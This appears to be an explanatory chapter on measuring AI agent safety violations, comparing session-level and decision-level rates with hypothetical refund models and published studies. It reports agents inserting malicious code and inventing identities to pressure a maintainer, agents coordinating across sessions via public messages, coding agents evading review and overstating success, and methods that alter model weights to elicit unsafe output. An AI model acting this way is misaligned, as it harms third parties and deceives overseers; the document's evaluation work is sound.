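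Running more sessions of the same scenarios won't help if violations occur only in a rare kind of scenario. Fifty clean sessions from ten scenarios, five from each, might only show that those ten scenarios are safe. If the scenario fully determines the outcome, the fifty sessions amount to ten independent trials, and the 95% upper confidence bound still allows for violations in up to 26% of new scenarios.

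There is good evidence that small changes in the input can matter this much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Repeating the same request also matters. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when the researchers took its most predictable answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples.

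If the tester doesn't know which of the three kinds of risk is greatest, the safest way to spend extra money is to add new scenarios, each with one session of about ten graded decisions. Each new scenario also adds a new session and new decisions, so it gives some protection against all three. Repeating a scenario makes sense when writing another is expensive or when the claim concerns only that scenario. Longer sessions are best when occasional slips are the main concern or when a violation might appear only late in a long queue.

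The minimum number of sessions depends on the bound the tester wants to claim. With no assumption about ρ, showing that the session-level violation rate is below 1% takes 299 clean sessions, which cost about $900 at the invented price of $3 per ten-decision session. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean sessions, which cost about $9,000.

### Forecasting violations that an evaluation is too small to show

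Ordinary sampling is impractical for much rarer behaviour, so researchers have tried to extrapolate instead. Because the same query can produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a safe one on the next, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query an elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that it produces a harmful answer. Some queries are far riskier than others, and a deployment larger than the evaluation will include riskier queries than any the evaluation contained.

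The researchers convert each query's probability of a harmful answer, p, to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of queries. The chance of at least one harmful answer across n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

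In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all evaluation sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers to these may not match what it does as an agent.

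The method assumes that deployment queries resemble evaluation queries, and the researchers tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. It also needs probabilities above zero, so it cannot extrapolate from fifty sessions without a violation. To apply it to refunds, the tester would have to run each scenario many times and estimate a separate violation rate for each.

Importance sampling makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample k answers from the altered model, and calculate

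estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of that answer under the original and altered models. An answer that the altered model produces a thousand times as often as the original counts for a thousandth as much. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason first.

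*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights and estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in its main tests, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Most of those events were the appearance of a particular word fragment in outputs of up to 50 tokens from two small models, which let the researchers check the estimates. A refund session runs to many thousands of tokens, and the correction p(x)/q(x) multiplies a ratio for every token, so a few samples can dominate the estimate. The altered model may also produce violations by only some of the possible routes. The estimate can then be far too low even though the correction factors in the sample look stable.

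For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI graded about 700,000 new responses, only one per real conversation, which avoids correlation within a conversation. With that many responses, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004% on the rate of a behaviour that never appeared. OpenAI claimed only a weaker bound of 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour, because it assumed that its audit would reliably notice a behaviour only after ten appearances and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

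Most of the forecasts for known misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but one was too low by a factor of 21. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the forecasting with public conversations, errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviours most closely tied to agents' work than for the others. A simulation can also be too small, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

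## Reporting session-level and decision-level rates side by side

Two people at the shop may want different rates from the same evaluation, and neither can calculate theirs from the other's. A supervisor who has to recheck the whole queue whenever the agent approves a forbidden refund needs the session-level rate, which measures how often a session contains at least one error. An accountant tracking the money lost on each forbidden refund needs the decision-level rate, which measures how often the agent errs when it has the chance.

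### Converting one rate into the other

Suppose an agent approves 2% of forbidden requests and each session contains ten. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a session is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.3, it is 8%. If the ten decisions always come out the same, it is 2%.

One relation holds whatever the pattern of violations:

decision-level rate = session-level rate × violations per affected session / decisions per session

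An affected session is one with at least one violation. In the example, the average number of violations per affected session is 1.1 at ρ = 0, 2.4 at ρ = 0.3 and 10 at ρ = 1. Because an affected session must contain between one and ten violations, a decision-level rate of 2% is compatible with any session-level rate from 2% to 20%. (The formula also works for sessions of different lengths, with the pooled decision-level rate and the average number of decisions.)

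The session-level rate also depends on how long the tester makes the sessions. The table keeps the decision-level rate at 2%.

| Graded decisions per session | Session-level rate at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 14% | 2% |

Two testers could test the same agent and find at least one error in 18% of sessions with ten forbidden requests and in 64% of sessions with fifty. The 18% alone isn't enough to predict the rate for longer sessions, because it could come from an agent that makes independent errors on 2% of requests or from one that approves everything in 18% of sessions and nothing in the rest. With fifty requests per session, the first agent's session-level rate would rise to 64%, while the second's would stay at 18%.

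If one evaluation grades ten decisions per session and another grades more, the simplest way to compare their session-level rates is to count only the first ten decisions in each session of the longer one. Readers can do this themselves if the tester reports which decision in each session was the first violation. The ten-decision rate is the share of sessions whose first violation came at or before the tenth decision.

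### Two models with thirty violations each

Two more hypothetical refund models, D and E, each face 50 sessions of ten forbidden requests. Each approves 30 of its 500 requests. Model D's violations fall in 25 sessions, 20 with one violation and five with two. Model E's fall in four sessions, two with seven violations and two with eight.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-level rate | 6% (30 of 500) | 6% (30 of 500) |
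| Clustered standard error | 0.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 95% interval | 4.2% to 7.8% | 0.3% to 11.7% |
| Session-level rate | 50% (25 of 50) | 8% (4 of 50) |
| 95% Wilson interval | 37% to 63% | 3% to 19% |
| Violations per affected session | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| Median position of the first violation | 5th request | 1st request |
| Estimated ICC | −0.02 | 0.71 |

Publishing only the decision-level rate would make these models look equal. The textbook formula would also give both a standard error of 1.1 points, which is slightly too large for D and far too small for E. A fifth bad session like E's other four would have raised its rate from 6% to 7.5%.

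The models also need different fixes. Closing each session at the first violation would prevent 26 of E's 30 violations but only 5 of D's. For D, the shop would need a check on every refund. For E, an engineer should first look for a common cause in the four bad transcripts, such as a misread policy.

If the evaluation itself closed sessions this way, the session-level rates would stay at 50% and 8%, but both models would have one violation per affected session, and the results would no longer show that E's violations come in long runs.

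The position of the first violation, which neither rate includes, determines how the session-level rate changes with queue length. If 14 of D's 25 affected sessions had a violation by the fifth request, cutting the queue from ten requests to five would lower D's session-level rate from 50% to 28%. E's rate would stay at 8%, since a session with seven or eight violations in ten requests must have its first by the fourth.

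### What to report

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, advises evaluators to report safety violations as well as success rates. Violations can be counted per session or per decision, and for most agent evaluations it is best to report both. The half-page template below does this, with the second column filled in for model E.

| Item | Entry for model E |
|---|---|
| Primary measure | Decision-level rate, named before the first session |
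| Sessions | 50, with no reruns |
| Scenarios | One set of thirty requests, in 50 shuffled orders |
| Graded decisions per session | 10 in every session |
| Decision-level rate | 6% (30 of 500), 95% interval 0.3% to 11.7%, clustered by session |
| Session-level rate | 8% (4 of 50) for sessions of ten decisions, 95% interval 3% to 19% |
| Violations per affected session | 7.5 on average |
| Position of the first violation | Request 1 in three affected sessions, request 2 in one |
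| ICC | 0.71, a rough estimate because only four sessions contain violations |
| Early endings | None. Sessions continue after a violation |

If sessions vary in length, the tester should report the range and average number of decisions per session, and say whether the decision-level rate pools all decisions or averages the session rates. Readers can use the line on scenarios to judge how far the result generalizes, and model E's entry should caution them that the evaluation covers only one set of requests.

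An extra line giving the number of sessions with each count of violations is more useful than any of the summary figures, because readers can use it to recompute both rates, the standard errors and the ICC, or to try a different analysis. For E, the line would read "46 sessions with none, two with seven, two with eight".

### When nobody has counted the opportunities

Incidents on the open internet don't come with a planned list of forbidden requests, as the refund evaluation does. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer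 to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI counted 19 such actions, or 1.9 per affected run. The session-level rate is 8.2%. A decision-level rate can't be calculated because nobody can count how many times an agent with a browser could have deceived a stranger but didn't.

The number of actions depends on how investigators divide events. If an agent creates a fake account, submits code and then uses the account to praise the code, investigators could count one action or three. The number of affected sessions depends much less on this choice, which is a good reason to make the session-level rate the primary measure when violations arise outside any planned list of decisions.

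Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. If the runs were independent and the first two models were equally risky, a difference as large as 9 in 43 against 1 in 35 would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

The 19 cases weren't independent. According to AISI, they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. That agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Because activity carried over between sessions, a session-based interval would also overstate the evidence. A careful analysis would group the linked runs and count each group once, but with so few groups it could hardly establish a difference between the models. The incident still shows that such behaviour is possible,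 since one run is enough to show that.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading the 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial AI, because the test removed safeguards that ordinary users have. It also argues that policymakers can't compare incidents when each institution counts different outcomes. A standard reporting form that listed the number of runs, the number affected and the rule for separating actions would partly solve this problem.

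The same problem arises on a larger scale in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from its own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. A language model graded each whole transcript by its worst moment. It found severe cases of agents weakening or avoiding review of their work in 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, and of overstating their success in 1.8%.

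These are session-level rates, and converting them to rates per tool call would be a mistake because most tool calls open a file or run a command and give the agent no chance to avoid a review. *SWE-chat* contains 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 calls per session. With one violation in each affected session, dividing by tool calls would reduce the 1.9% to roughly 0.03%.

The 1.9% probably understates the risk in projects that have reviews. Many sessions contained no check that an agent could evade, so they could only count as clean. If, hypothetically, a quarter of sessions had such a check, the rate among those would be 7.6%. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. An interval for the rate therefore has to treat each user as a cluster. A report should also give the number of users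 and the rate among sessions that contained a check an agent could evade.

### Rates that don't share a denominator

Some evaluations publish figures that look like a decision-level rate and a session-level rate but measure different things. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents shared by a team. For example, an agent arranging a meeting may need to know that a colleague is busy from ten to eleven but shouldn't reveal that the colleague has a medical appointment. The table shows the results for two models when each user had a separate agent and the agents messaged one another directly.

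| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts that the agents shared | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | 13.4% | 13.1% |
| Runs that failed | 86.7% | 79.6% |
| Required facts that the agents gathered | 53.9% | 69.4% |

A run can fail because the agents miss a fact that the task requires, as well as because they share an inappropriate one, so the third row is not the session-level counterpart of the first two. GPT-5.6 Sol shared fewer inappropriate facts but failed more often, which may be entirely because it was poor at gathering required facts. Either model could have the higher share of runs with at least one leak.

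The rows also combine runs differently. Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run, but they counted failures in each run separately. GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.2% could therefore mean a per-run leak rate between 3.1%, if no fact leaked twice, and 9.2%, if the same facts leaked every time. Counting a leak in any of the three runs is a sensible way to identify which facts are at risk. To compare leaks with the failure rate, though, readers need the leak rate for a single run and the share of runs with a leak.

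A run-level measure can also fail to distinguish between models at all. In the design where every user shared one agent, the researchers set the rate of facts reaching the wrong user at 100%, because the agent held everyone's information. Every run therefore counted as a failure for every model, although the share of inappropriate facts the models surfaced ranged from 19.3% to 49.5%.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the template. Its agents work through data analyses from industrial quality control, where an early check may show that a later step would be invalid. For instance, if a study finds that the inspectors can't judge parts consistently, the agent shouldn't analyse their reject counts. The 97 tasks come from 15 industrial cases and contain 300 graded decisions, about three per task.

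At points where Peng and colleagues could vary the data so that the right choice changed, 13 models chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should have stopped or taken another route. Success rates for whole tasks were much lower than 92%. Depending on the model, the agent followed the entire correct route in at least one of three attempts on 23% to 37% of tasks, and in all three on 10% to 29%. Agents made every graded decision correctly in 100 of 403 first attempts at tasks that should have ended early, and completed the correct route in only six of 234 first attempts at tasks that required a detour. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling whole industrial cases, since tasks from one case share a structure.

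GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in 82% of the 248 decisions where it should have continued and 23% of the 52 where it should have stopped or diverted, or 72% of all 300. When the instructions added that stopping was a complete answer, those rates changed to 67% and 79%, or 69% overall. A pooled decision-level rate alone would have shown a small decline and hidden that the agent had become far better at stopping and noticeably worse at continuing. The refund evaluation avoids this problem by reporting the approval rate for permitted requests separately.

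The grading rule affects the rates at both levels. Peng and colleagues count a route as wrong if the agent runs a forbidden calculation, even if its report ignores the result. Human experts reviewed a sample of the reports from 11 models and estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions to stop or divert that they reached. Under the stricter rule, the error rate for that sample is 83%. A manager who reads only the reports would care about the 47% figure, while a laboratory that pays for each forbidden test would care about the 83%.

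### Patients, polyps and litters

Radiologists have long reported accuracy both per patient and per lesion. *Accuracy of CT Colonography for Detection of Large Adenomas and Cancers* (Johnson et al., 2008) reports a trial in which CT scans for bowel cancer screening identified 90% of patients with a large growth but only 84% of the large growths themselves. The rate per patient can be higher because a patient with two growths counts as identified even if the scan shows only one.

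For screening, the rate per patient is more useful, because one finding is enough to send the patient for a colonoscopy, where the doctor can look for the rest. A surgeon who plans to remove every tumour from a liver needs the rate per lesion, since missing one of three could make the operation fail. Nobody can count the places in a scan where a false lesion might appear, so studies of lesion detection often report false alarms per scan instead of a false-alarm rate per location.

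Toxicology has a closer match to the refund sessions. To test whether a chemical causes birth defects, toxicologists give it to pregnant rats and examine the fetuses, which resemble others in their litter because they share a mother. Suppose 12 of 240 fetuses in 20 equal litters have a malformation. The fetus-level rate is 5% whether the 12 come from one litter or from 12 different ones, but the litter-level rate is 5% in the first case and 60% in the second. The OECD's guideline for these studies, Test Guideline 414, makes the litter the unit of statistical analysis, and reports normally give both the fetuses and the litters affected. D. A. Williams's *The Analysis of Binary Responses from Toxicological Experiments Involving Reproduction and Teratogenicity* (1975) proposed the beta-binomial model for litter data.

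A chemical that kills damaged embryos leaves fewer malformed fetuses to count, so it can look safer as it becomes more lethal. Toxicologists therefore report embryo deaths alongside malformations. The refund tester should likewise report both violations and the requests the agent never reached because a session ended early.

Sessions differ from litters because a rat's litter has a natural size, whereas the tester chose to put ten forbidden requests in a session. The percentage of affected litters is roughly comparable between two laboratories that use the same strain of rat, but the percentage of affected sessions can change severalfold with the length of the queue. A session-level rate describes real use only if the evaluation's sessions resemble real ones in length and in how often forbidden requests appear.

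### Which number to put in the headline

Publishing two rates makes it easier to quote selectively, even when every figure quoted is accurate. When sessions are equally long, the decision-level rate cannot exceed the session-level rate, so everyone knows in advance which one will make a model look better. D's developer could advertise that D refuses 94% of forbidden refunds, and a critic could reply that it breaks the rules in half of its sessions. In a comparison, E's developer would cite the session-level rates, 8% for E against 50% for D, and D's developer would answer that both models approve 6% of forbidden requests.

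Reporting both rates does let a developer quote the more flattering one, but publishing a single rate wouldn't solve the problem. The developer would still choose the flattering rate, but would do so privately before publication, and readers couldn't find out the other one. With both rates and the session length in the same table, a critic can at least correct a misleading quotation.

Naming the primary measure in advance gives better protection if someone checks. Medical researchers have to register their main outcomes before a trial, yet many still change them. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found misreported outcomes in 58. So a tester should publish the choice, with a date, before running any sessions, because others can't check a private note.

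A report should also have only one headline rate and give the other rate in the same sentence, as in "Model D approved 6% of forbidden requests, and half of its ten-request sessions contained at least one approval." If the two rates rank the models differently, that difference should appear in the same paragraph.

For the refund evaluation, the decision-level rate is the better headline figure, because the shop loses money on each approval and the tester chose the length of the queue. The session-level rate would be better for an agent that could leak a customer database, where the first violation does most of the damage. In that case, the test sessions should be about as long as the agent's sessions in practice.
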